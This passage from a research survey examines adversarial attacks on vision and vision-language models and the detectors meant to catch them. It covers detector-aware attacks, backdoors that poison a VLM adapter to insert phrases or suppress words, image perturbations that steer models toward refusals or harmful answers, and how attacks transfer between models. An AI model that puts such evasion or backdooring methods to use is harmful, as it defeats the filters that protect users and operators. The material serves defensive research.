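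The gradients help to explain why an almost perfect AUC offered so little protection. Fooling the model conflicted with lowering the layer-based score, but not enough to prevent an attack. The median cosine similarity between the two gradients was −0.76, and removing the conflicting part from a gradient at that angle leaves 65% of its length. To first order, an attacker who measures perturbations by Euclidean length would need one about 1.5 times as large.

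None of these tests targets a named concept. Reaching "zebra" through stripes uses more of the perturbation budget, so an attacker who insists on that route has less left for lowering the detector's score. How much less would depend on the angle between the concept gradient and the detector's gradient, which is easy to measure.

### Secrecy, randomness and limited queries

Attackers defeated the detectors of 2017 without their weights and GeoDetect without its reference images, using copies built from similar data. Defenders can still argue that real attackers rarely know everything, since an operator can keep the detector secret. For response profiles, this could include the choice of prompts. Secrecy probably helps most when the attacker cannot guess what kind of check the operator runs.

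Randomness has worked better, since it forced the fivefold increase in perturbation size. If an operator drew new random transformations or prompts for each image, the attacker would have to find a perturbation that works on average across them, and a separate pixel check might detect the larger change. That advantage would shrink if the attacker also included the pixel check in the objective.

Limiting the number of queries helps when the attacker can learn about the system only by submitting images. Yun and colleagues let an attacker send 1,000 queries to the classifier. The classifier kept the right answer for 5.5% of the images without the detector, and the attack failed on 97.6% with it. The attack used only the classifier's output and did not try to lower the detector's score, so the result mainly shows that an attacker who is unaware of the detector fails. Query limits also do little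 when the protected model is a public version of CLIP, because the attacker can do all the work on a private copy.

A defender can also train the detector on the attacks that evade it, as *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) proposes. In each round, an attack searches for the perturbation that the detector handles worst, and the defender adjusts the detector's weights to handle it better. This slows training, and Tramèr's theorem suggests that the gains are about as hard to achieve as those from training a robust classifier.

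Defenders can also combine a detector with such a classifier. When Yun and colleagues did this, the two-term attack succeeded on fewer than 7% of images at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 77% to 79% for the ordinary classifier. Much of this protection presumably comes from the classifier, which is hard to fool within the budget even without a detector.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

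A detector that the attacker doesn't know about can still be impractical, because clean images vastly outnumber attacked ones on most services. If a share π of all images is attacked, the share of alarms that are real is

π × detection rate / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate).

Response profiles detect 92.85% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate. If one image in 1,000 is attacked, 100,000 images will include 100 attacked ones, and the detector will catch about 93 of them. It will also flag 5% of the 99,900 clean images, which is 4,995 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 55 will be real.

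The table adds two estimates that use the bell-curve assumption from above:

| Setting | Attacks caught | False alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware attacker, 5% false alarms | 93 of 100 | 4,995 | 1 in 55 |
| Unaware attacker, 1% false alarms (estimate) | 79 of 100 | 999 | 1 in 14 |
| Detector-aware attacker, 5% false alarms (estimate) | 37 of 100 | 4,995 | 1 in 136 |

For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. At that rate, a test with 10,000 clean images would produce only about nine false alarms, too few to measure the rate precisely. Carlini and Wagner recommended in 2017 that researchers report the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate, but many of the papers discussed here still report only an AUC.

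The result depends strongly on how common attacks are. If one image in ten is attacked, as might happen at a checkpoint that people have a reason to deceive, two alarms in three are real. The response to an alarm also matters. Sending 5% of all images to human reviewers would overwhelm most services, but passing them to a slower second check may be practical. If the second check had the same rates and its errors were independent, about one alarm in four would be real after both. In practice, an image odd enough to trigger one check is likely to trigger the other too.

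### Ordinary edits and trigger concepts

A false-alarm rate depends on the images as well as the detector. Yun and colleagues set their threshold so that about 5% of 5,000 clean images scored above it, and it then flagged 5.58% of another 5,000 clean images from the same source. When the clean images changed severely, the same threshold could flag far too many. Resetting it with clean images of the new kind brought the rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4% for all five changes they tried.

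CLIP poses an added difficulty because people use it on almost any kind of picture. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) describes a defence that first decides whether an image needs repair. When that decision was based only on how far CLIP's response to the image drifted, its accuracy on clean images varied considerably across 12 datasets. An operator who receives holiday photographs, screenshots and scanned documents through the same channel might need a separate threshold for each.

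Ordinary edits can also cause false alarms. Sharpening and enlargement alter the high frequencies that pixel checks examine, as the super-resolution experiments showed. Response checks that blur the image may flag harmless images with fine print or thin lines, because blurring removes details the model's answer depends on. These errors affect some users more than others. Someone whose phone sharpens every photo could trigger the alarm each time.

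An operator who knows the trigger concept could flag every image that shows it, at the 1% threshold used earlier. In 100,000 images containing 100 attacks, this would catch all 100 but also flag 999 harmless images, so one alarm in 11 would be real. If the operator knew only that the trigger was one of 30 concepts that do not overlap, and flagged all 30, only one alarm in about 300 would be real. A rule against water would constantly flag a person who photographs lakes.

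### Latency

Checks also take time. Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured several of them on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, with one CIFAR-10 image at a time. The times include the image encoder:

| Check | Time per image |
|---|---|
| Class confidence | 5.88 ms |
| Nearest neighbours | 6.01 ms |
| Mahalanobis distance | 6.12 ms |
| Response profile, original image only | 12.83 ms |
| Response profile, original and three altered copies | 29.27 ms |

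The full profile takes 29 milliseconds per image, which a person waiting for an answer would not notice. For a service that checks a million images a day, that adds up to about 8.1 hours of processor time, compared with 1.6 hours for class confidence. Most of the difference comes from running the encoder four times. The version that examines only the original image is more than twice as fast, but it lacks the stability features. In the test with PGD on CIFAR-10, a detector without those features caught 86.55% of attacked images at a 5% false alarm rate, about six percentage points less than the full version.

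The directional bias score needs 31 altered copies of each image. At the speed of the confidence check, running the encoder on the original and all the copies one after another would take almost 190 milliseconds, although a processor can handle many copies at once. The copies also slow down an attacker who knows the detector, because every optimisation step has to include them. But the attacker does this extra computation only for the few images under attack, while the operator has to process the copies for every image that arrives.

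## How the answer differs for models that generate text or images

A classifier chooses one label from a fixed list, and an attack succeeds once the image crosses the boundary between two labels. A vision-language model that writes captions or answers questions makes a new choice at every token, which is a word or part of a word. The probability of a whole answer y to a question q about an image x is

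P(y | x, q) = Π_t P(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}, x, q),

so no single boundary separates right answers from wrong ones. If an attacker wants an exact sentence of ten tokens and raises the probability of each to 95%, the whole sentence appears only 60% of the time. An attacker who just wants the model to refuse may need to change only the first few tokens, because the rest of the answer depends on them.

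The relevant directions also lie in a different part of the model, the language model's layers. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors. A small network, called an adapter or projector, converts these into the format of word embeddings, and the language model processes them together with the question. Whether the model refuses or mentions somebody's age depends on activations in the language model's layers. A response check that examines only the image encoder's output may miss the direction that matters, even though every pixel change passes through the encoder first.

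One altered image can affect the answers to many questions, so the attacker does not need to know what the user will ask. It is also harder to tell whether the attack succeeded, because a free-text answer can disclose, omit or hint at something in many ways.

### Pixel changes that imitate a steering vector

Adding a steering vector to a model's activations requires access to the running model. PrivMark, a privacy method from Xing and colleagues, produces a similar effect by altering an image's pixels. The owner of a photograph alters it before publishing it, so that models will describe the scene without mentioning the person's age, gender, race, eye colour or weight.

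The steering vector comes from pairs of answers:

1. The researchers collect two answers to the same prompt about the same image. One might mention "a person" on a park bench and the other "a young woman with brown eyes".
2. They feed each answer to the model and record the activations H at several layers of the language model.
3. They subtract the activations for the revealing answer y⁻ from those for the discreet answer y⁺, then average over word positions and pairs: v = E[H(y⁺) − H(y⁻)].

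This vector is a difference of means, like PatternCAV, but with closely matched comparison examples. In the 4,397 pairs for descriptions, only the personal details differ systematically, which should keep most unrelated concepts out of the vector. A second vector, from 4,526 pairs, separates refusals from direct answers to questions such as "What is the age of the person in the picture?" The two vectors are nearly perpendicular in all three models tested, so moving the activations along one barely moves them along the other.

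The next step is to find a perturbation that shifts the activations in the same direction as v. With ΔH = H(x + δ, q) − H(x, q), the task for one vector is to

minimise −cos(ΔH, v) + 0.1 ‖ΔH_⊥‖², subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 26/255,

where ΔH_⊥ is the part of the shift perpendicular to v. The method sums both terms over the chosen layers and averages them over token positions. It then runs 100 steps of projected gradient descent, which takes 12 to 15 seconds per image on a model with seven billion parameters.

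The cosine does not depend on the overall length of the shift. If v points along the first axis, shifts of (3, 1) and (30, 10) have the same cosine, although the second has ten times as much perpendicular movement. The second term is a penalty that limits this movement. Xing and colleagues justify it by saying that the cosine does not respond to growth perpendicular to v, which isn't quite right, because the cosine falls if only the perpendicular part grows. The penalty might also make the attack harder to catch with distance-based detectors, since they rely on features moving in unusual directions.

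The table shows results for the models on which the researchers computed the perturbations. The first two columns give the reduction in words that reveal personal details, and the last gives the accuracy on unrelated questions for images altered to change descriptions. The refusal results come from separate perturbations.

| Model | Reduction with PrivMark | Reduction with random noise | Refusals, before and after | Accuracy on other questions, before and after |
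|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.8% | 1.5% | 2.8%, 72.7% | 62.3%, 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 69.4% | 44.9% | 9.0%, 56.7% | 63.1%, 50.0% |
| InternVL3 | 85.9% | 7.0% | 53.7%, 85.7% | 60.6%, 45.5% |

The random noise, which had the same perturbation budget, achieved almost two thirds of PrivMark's reduction on Qwen2.5-VL, so much of the effect on that model may come from a degraded picture. On the other two models, steering clearly accounts for most of the effect. The loss of accuracy on unrelated questions also shows that one perturbation can affect prompts it was not optimised for. The evidence for steering across prompts is narrower, because the researchers tested three description prompts and five direct questions and drew the optimisation prompts from the same set.

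The results also depend on how the researchers score the answers. Their main measure counts words from a list, which would miss a phrase like "in her thirties". When a language model judged the answers instead, the reduction on InternVL3 fell from 85.9% to 77.6%. For a method that adds the steering vector directly to the activations, the refusal rate on the same model fell from 94.4% to 73.7%. Gender was especially hard to suppress on LLaVA-1.5 because English pronouns reveal it. The reduction for gender was 23.3%, compared with 59.6% to 71.9% for the other attributes. One description of an altered photograph of an older man mentioned "a person" reading on a bench, but a later sentence called him "he".

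### What a filter could find in a steered image

Xing and colleagues did not test any detector, but some of their results bear on detection. Their budget of 26/255 is about three times as large as those in the CLIP attacks described earlier, which should make the changes easier for a pixel check to detect. In the closest comparison, the visual jailbreak tests by Yang and colleagues, a pixel check became more accurate as the budget grew. However, causing refusals took a smaller budget. On LLaVA-1.5, the refusal rate reached 75% to 80% at 8/255, whereas the reduction in personal details did not rise sharply until 16/255. The refusal attack acts on the last position before the answer begins, so a small shift there may be enough.

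The perturbations may also share a recognisable pattern. Each optimisation starts from the output of a small generator network, and these starting perturbations were almost the same for every image (mean cosine similarity 0.952). If the finished perturbations kept this pattern, an operator who knew the pattern could search for it. Later steps may hide it, though, because the starting perturbations have a length of only about 6.3, compared with about 40 for one that uses the full budget for every value of a 224 by 224 image, if both are measured on the scale from 0 to 1.

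JPEG compression weakens the steering. Saving the altered image at quality 90 lowered the refusal rate on LLaVA-1.5 from 72.7% to 44.8%, and stronger compression (quality 50) lowered it to 23.7%. Shrinking the image by a tenth hardly changed the refusal rate. A response check could therefore compare the model's activations before and after compression, much as the directional bias score does for CLIP. Comparing the written answers would be less reliable, because harmless changes to a clean image can also alter the wording.

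Even a perfect detector of perturbations would not show whether the person who added one meant harm. Suppose 1% of uploaded photographs carry a privacy perturbation and 0.1% carry an attack. A detector that catches both kinds and never flags an unaltered image would flag ten privacy perturbations for every attack. Blocking all flagged images would penalise people for protecting their privacy. But Xing and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could use the same method to evade a legitimate system that depends on these attributes.

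VISOR++, a related method, uses images to steer more general behaviours, such as refusal and excessive agreement with the user. The written prompt stays the same, so a text filter has nothing to detect, but an image filter might still detect the steering image.

### Concept backdoors in captions and answers

Shen and colleagues call their two backdoors Concept-Thresholding Poisoning (CTP), which inserts a fixed phrase, and CBL-Guided Unseen Backdoor (CGUB), which suppresses a chosen word such as "cat". CBL stands for concept bottleneck layer. The attacker retrains only the adapter and leaves the image encoder and the language model unchanged.

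CTP scores each training image with a small classifier for the trigger concept, such as "dog", and adds the phrase to the captions of the highest-scoring 1%. Because these examples are so rare, the training objective gives them extra weight:

L = L_clean + γ L_poison.

Each term is an average over its own group of examples. For LLaVA on the Flickr8k photo collection, the attack never succeeded with γ = 1 and always succeeded with γ = 1,000.

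CGUB trains an extra layer that describes the model's state with 100 concepts, such as "pointed ears" and "soft fur", and predicts the next word from them. The attacker then picks the 20 concepts that contribute most to the word "cat" and trains the model to set them to zero. Another term in the objective keeps the model's original output close to the concept layer's output, so the change carries over to the original output. The attacker can then discard the extra layer, which restores the model's original architecture.

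The table gives the attack success rates for captions. The columns show the training dataset. The CGUB results are for the word "cat", and all come from tests on COCO photographs, because the other two datasets contain few cats.

| Attack and model | Flickr8k | Flickr30k | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTP, LLaVA | 100% | 95.8% | 100% |
| CTP, BLIP-2 | 83.0% | 100% | 96.2% |
| CGUB, LLaVA | 34.1% | 70.5% | 98.9% |

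CTP also works for question answering. On the OK-VQA dataset, it succeeded 98.1% of the time with LLaVA and 82.4% with BLIP-2. CGUB's success on Qwen2.5-VL ranged from 47.1% for "shirt" to 98.8% for "black".

These CTP results avoid the problem with C²Attack's airplanes. An untouched model would not be expected to write "bad model with backdoor injection" under a picture of a dog, so the phrase is clear evidence of the backdoor. However, the samples can be small. Shen and colleagues give an example in which 30 of Flickr8k's 1,000 test images contain the trigger, so each of those 30 changes the success rate by more than three percentage points. The attack also lowered LLaVA's caption quality on COCO, where CIDEr, a standard score, fell from 137.8 to 118.0 on images without the trigger.

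CGUB's success rates should be read with more caution. An attack counts as successful if a clean model writes "cat" and the backdoored model doesn't, so "kitten" would count. When Shen and colleagues had a language model sort the 174 successes with the COCO-trained model, 126 replaced the cat with something else, 26 used a synonym and 22 left the animal out. Counting only replacements reduces the success rate from 98.9% to about 72%. The claim that the attack works on an unseen word also applies only to the second stage of training. The researchers removed captions containing the word from that stage, but not from the training of the concept layer.

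Shen and colleagues tested only one image defence, an autoencoder, and only against CTP, not CGUB. It stopped the backdoors with pixel triggers but not CTP. This agrees with the classifier results, where C²Attack also survived an autoencoder. However, Refool survived it too, even though it changes the pixels. Shen and colleagues did not report a counterpart to the SCALE-UP test or any other attempt to flag triggered images.

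The image encoder is unchanged, so an operator cannot use its features, or those of a separate clean model, to distinguish an attacker's photograph of a dog from a harmless one. The backdoor takes effect only from the adapter onwards, so the operator would have to examine the language model's activations or compare its answer with a clean model's.

An output filter could also catch CTP's conspicuous phrase. CGUB would be harder to catch this way, because "a dog eating a banana" is an ordinary caption unless the filter also checks the picture. But an audit could find some of CGUB's side effects. After the attack on "cat", the backdoored model also left out "mouse" in 80% of the relevant cases and "teddy" in 97%, compared with 20% and 52% for the clean model.

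### Why some attacks do not transfer

An operator might run the filter on a separate encoder that the attacker has not targeted, but whether this helps depends on how perturbations transfer between models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks on the data, which change a model's input, from attacks on the representation, which change its internal activations directly.

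The proof uses two networks that give the same output for every input but represent it differently. The first computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the representation and w contains the output weights. The second uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix, so the two changes cancel out. A pixel change therefore has the same effect on both outputs. But adding a vector δ to the representation changes the first output by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ).

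In two dimensions, let w and δ both be (1, 0), and let Q rotate vectors by 90 degrees. The attack changes the first network's output by 1, but Qδ is (0, 1), so the second network's output doesn't change. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the best attack on the first network changes the second network's output by an average of about √(2/(πH)) times as much, ignoring sign. That is 3.5% for 512 dimensions and 1.2% for 4,096. The formula from Gupta and colleagues shows the average effect shrinking in proportion to 1/√H, although they write that it falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. Their bound on the probability of strong transfer does fall exponentially.

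The experiments follow the same pattern. The researchers trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Perturbations of the images often worked on classifiers they had not been computed for, while perturbations of the internal features mostly failed, apart from some success at the first layer. The smallest perturbation budget was 0.25, far above that of typical direction perturbations, so the transfer rates may not apply to smaller ones.

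For language models, Gupta and colleagues optimised 80 vectors placed in front of a harmful request. The vectors rarely worked on independently developed models but often worked on fine-tuned versions of the same model. Corresponding activations had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 between the fine-tuned versions and below 0.05 between the independent models.

Images fed to vision-language models do not fit this division well. They are input data, but Gupta and colleagues argue that to the language model they are more like a change to its activations, because each adapter translates pictures in its own way. This would explain why two earlier studies could not transfer image jailbreaks between such models. Text added to the prompt did transfer to some models, with success rates of up to 100%. When the researchers optimised the adapter's output vectors instead of the picture, those vectors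 also transferred.

PrivMark's images transferred partially to other models. Images computed on LLaVA-1.5 reduced the personal details in InternVL3's descriptions by 42.9%, compared with 7.0% for noise. On GPT-4o, an older commercial model, the reduction was 20.3%, compared with 13.2% for noise. Similar steering vectors do not seem to explain the transfer well. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 have closely aligned vectors, with cosine similarities above 0.7. Yet images computed on Qwen2.5-VL reduced the details in InternVL3's descriptions by 43.6%, hardly more than those from LLaVA-1.5. Xing and colleagues suggest that the transfer loss arises where the encoder and adapter turn pixels into activations.

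### A filter built on a different encoder

The proof does not directly answer the operator's question, because a filter on a second encoder receives the attacker's pixels, not an activation vector. Gupta and colleagues did not test such a filter either, but their experiments suggest when a second model would be useful.

If a perturbation has little effect on the second encoder, a filter that monitors a concept reading from that encoder may not detect it. In the running example, the protected model might represent the altered horse as striped while the second encoder still represents it as plain. The operator should therefore compare the two models and treat disagreement as a warning. If the perturbation transfers well, both models may make the same mistake, and comparing them would not reveal it.

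The second model should therefore be as independent of the protected one as possible. A fine-tuned copy of the same encoder is a poor choice because models with similar representations are more likely to make the same errors. Outputs are harder to compare for text generators than for classifiers, since two good models can describe the same clean photograph in different words. Asking both models the same short factual question would make their answers easier to compare. An attacker who knows the second model can include it in the optimisation, although changing both models' outputs may require a larger pixel change.

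A concept vector measured in one model must also be translated into another model's coordinates before a filter can use it there. The proof shows that two networks can behave identically even though the same coordinates mean different things in each. A filter that copied the "striped" vector from one encoder to another without translating it might measure something close to a random direction.

### Detectors that examine the language model's activations

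Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via a Single Vector*, tested both the use of a single direction as a detector and its translation to another model. Their detector, NEARSIDE, looks for images that make a model give harmful answers. It works as follows:

1. The model processes pairs of inputs, each with one attacked and one clean image.
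2. For each input, the detector records the activations E at the last token before the answer, in the last layer of the language model.
3. The average difference between the activations for attacked and clean inputs gives the attack direction d.
4. The detector projects a new input's activations onto d and flags the input if the result exceeds a threshold, which is the average projection of all the training inputs.

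NEARSIDE needs one pass through the model and no generated answer. On LLaVA, this took an average of 0.14 seconds.

To test it, Huang and colleagues built RADAR, a set of 4,000 pairs of clean and attacked images covering two models. They kept a pair only if two automatic judges rated the answer to the attacked image harmful and the answer to the clean image harmless. This removes failed attacks, which is reasonable for measuring detection of successful ones. But it also removes clean images that already led to harmful answers, so the measured false-alarm rate covers only part of ordinary traffic.

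The false-alarm rates in the table below are calculated from the published accuracy and detection rates, which is possible because each test set has equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs. The harmful requests or sentences in the three sets come from different collections.

| Model | Test set | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | HH-rlhf | 78.2% | 9.4% |
| LLaVA | D-corpus | 88.4% | 0.4% |
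| LLaVA | Harm-Data | 43.0% | 1.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | HH-rlhf | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| MiniGPT-4 | D-corpus | 63.2% | 1.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Harm-Data | 100% | 0% |

The direction separates attacked from clean inputs fairly well, but one threshold does not suit all requests. The activations at the last token depend on the question as well as the image, which may be why the scores shift between test sets. For LLaVA on Harm-Data, Huang and colleagues report that a lower threshold would catch 87.6% of attacks with an F1 score of 0.900, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 7%. They found this threshold from the test results, so an operator could not count on choosing it in advance.

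NEARSIDE was much more accurate than JailGuard, a detector that alters the image in several ways and compares the model's answers. But JailGuard's accuracy on these sets was only 46% to 58%, so this result is weak evidence of how NEARSIDE compares with stronger methods.

To use the direction in another model, Huang and colleagues fitted a linear translation between the two models' activations on 5,000 clean inputs. Without the translation, performance fell considerably, as expected from the proof by Gupta and colleagues. With it, the direction from MiniGPT-4 caught 71.0% to 96.8% of attacks on LLaVA but also flagged 22% to 58% of clean inputs. When the direction from LLaVA was used on MiniGPT-4, the false-alarm rate was 5% to 20%. The direction evidently transfers some information between the models, but too little for a practical filter on LLaVA.

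The main experiments do not include an attacker who knows about NEARSIDE. Such an attacker could add the projection onto d to the objective, since the projection's gradient is easy to compute. The attack would be difficult only if the model could not give the harmful answer without moving along d, which nobody has shown.

A directional detector might be better than a pixel check at distinguishing harmful steering from privacy protection. NEARSIDE's direction points from harmless towards harmful answers, while PrivMark's second vector points towards refusals. NEARSIDE might therefore score a PrivMark image no higher than an ordinary photograph, even though the image's pixels are heavily altered. Running NEARSIDE on PrivMark's images would be a simple way to test this.

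PIP, another detector for these models, examines attention, which determines how much the model draws on each part of its input. It gives the model a question unrelated to the user's, such as whether the picture contains some random object, and checks for an unusual attention pattern. This relies on the fact that one altered image can affect many prompts. PrivMark's results suggest that PIP would detect some attacks better than others. On LLaVA-1.5, the perturbation for descriptions lowered accuracy on unrelated questions by 14.7 percentage points, but the one for refusals lowered it by only 4.2 points. Attention could still change when the answer does not, so accuracy is only a rough guide to what PIP would detect.

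### Image generators

A model that generates pictures usually receives a written prompt, so there are no input pixels to check. A word filter blocks prompts that contain listed terms and, like a pixel check, examines only the submitted input. A check in text-embedding space is a response check because it runs the prompt through a text encoder and measures how close the result is to a forbidden concept.

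Suppose an operator wants to stop an image generator from drawing zebras. A word filter blocks "a zebra" but not "a wild horse with black and white stripes". An embedding check with a cosine similarity threshold of 0.80 would catch the second prompt if its similarity to "a zebra" were 0.88, but it would also block the harmless prompt "a horse under a striped blanket" if that scored 0.82. An attacker could also keep rewording the request until its similarity fell below 0.80 and the generator still drew a zebra.

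Text prompts have no direct equivalent of the perturbation budget. An attacker can change every pixel value in an image by a tiny amount, but replacing a word in a prompt is a visible change. The attacker can still search for a string that looks meaningless to a person but that the text encoder maps close to "zebra". A word filter would accept the string. An embedding check that uses the generator's own encoder would have a good chance of catching it, because the check examines the same vector that guides the picture. A check that uses a different encoder could miss the string, because it might have no particular meaning in that encoder. If the generator also accepts a reference image, the attacker can use pixel perturbations again, and the operator needs an image check as well.

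Concept bottleneck generators apply the idea of concept bottleneck classifiers to image synthesis. They compute scores for named concepts, and these scores help determine the image. An operator could therefore also check for perturbations by reading a score, such as the one for "striped", before the generator produces the image. The score must stay stable under harmless changes, whether semantic, such as replacing "horse" with "pony", or geometric, such as rotating a reference image by a few degrees. If these changes raise the score, the filter will produce false alarms.

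Monitoring the scores also requires that the picture depend on them. If information about stripes can reach the picture by another route, a low "striped" score does not rule out a zebra. CGUB shows how far a concept layer can diverge from a model's output. In its Flickr8k experiment with "cat", captions produced through the concept layer avoided the word 98.9% of the time, while captions from the model's original output avoided it only 34.1% of the time. That experiment concerned text, and its concept layer ran alongside the original output instead of controlling it. A generator whose output depended entirely on its concept scores would be easier to monitor.
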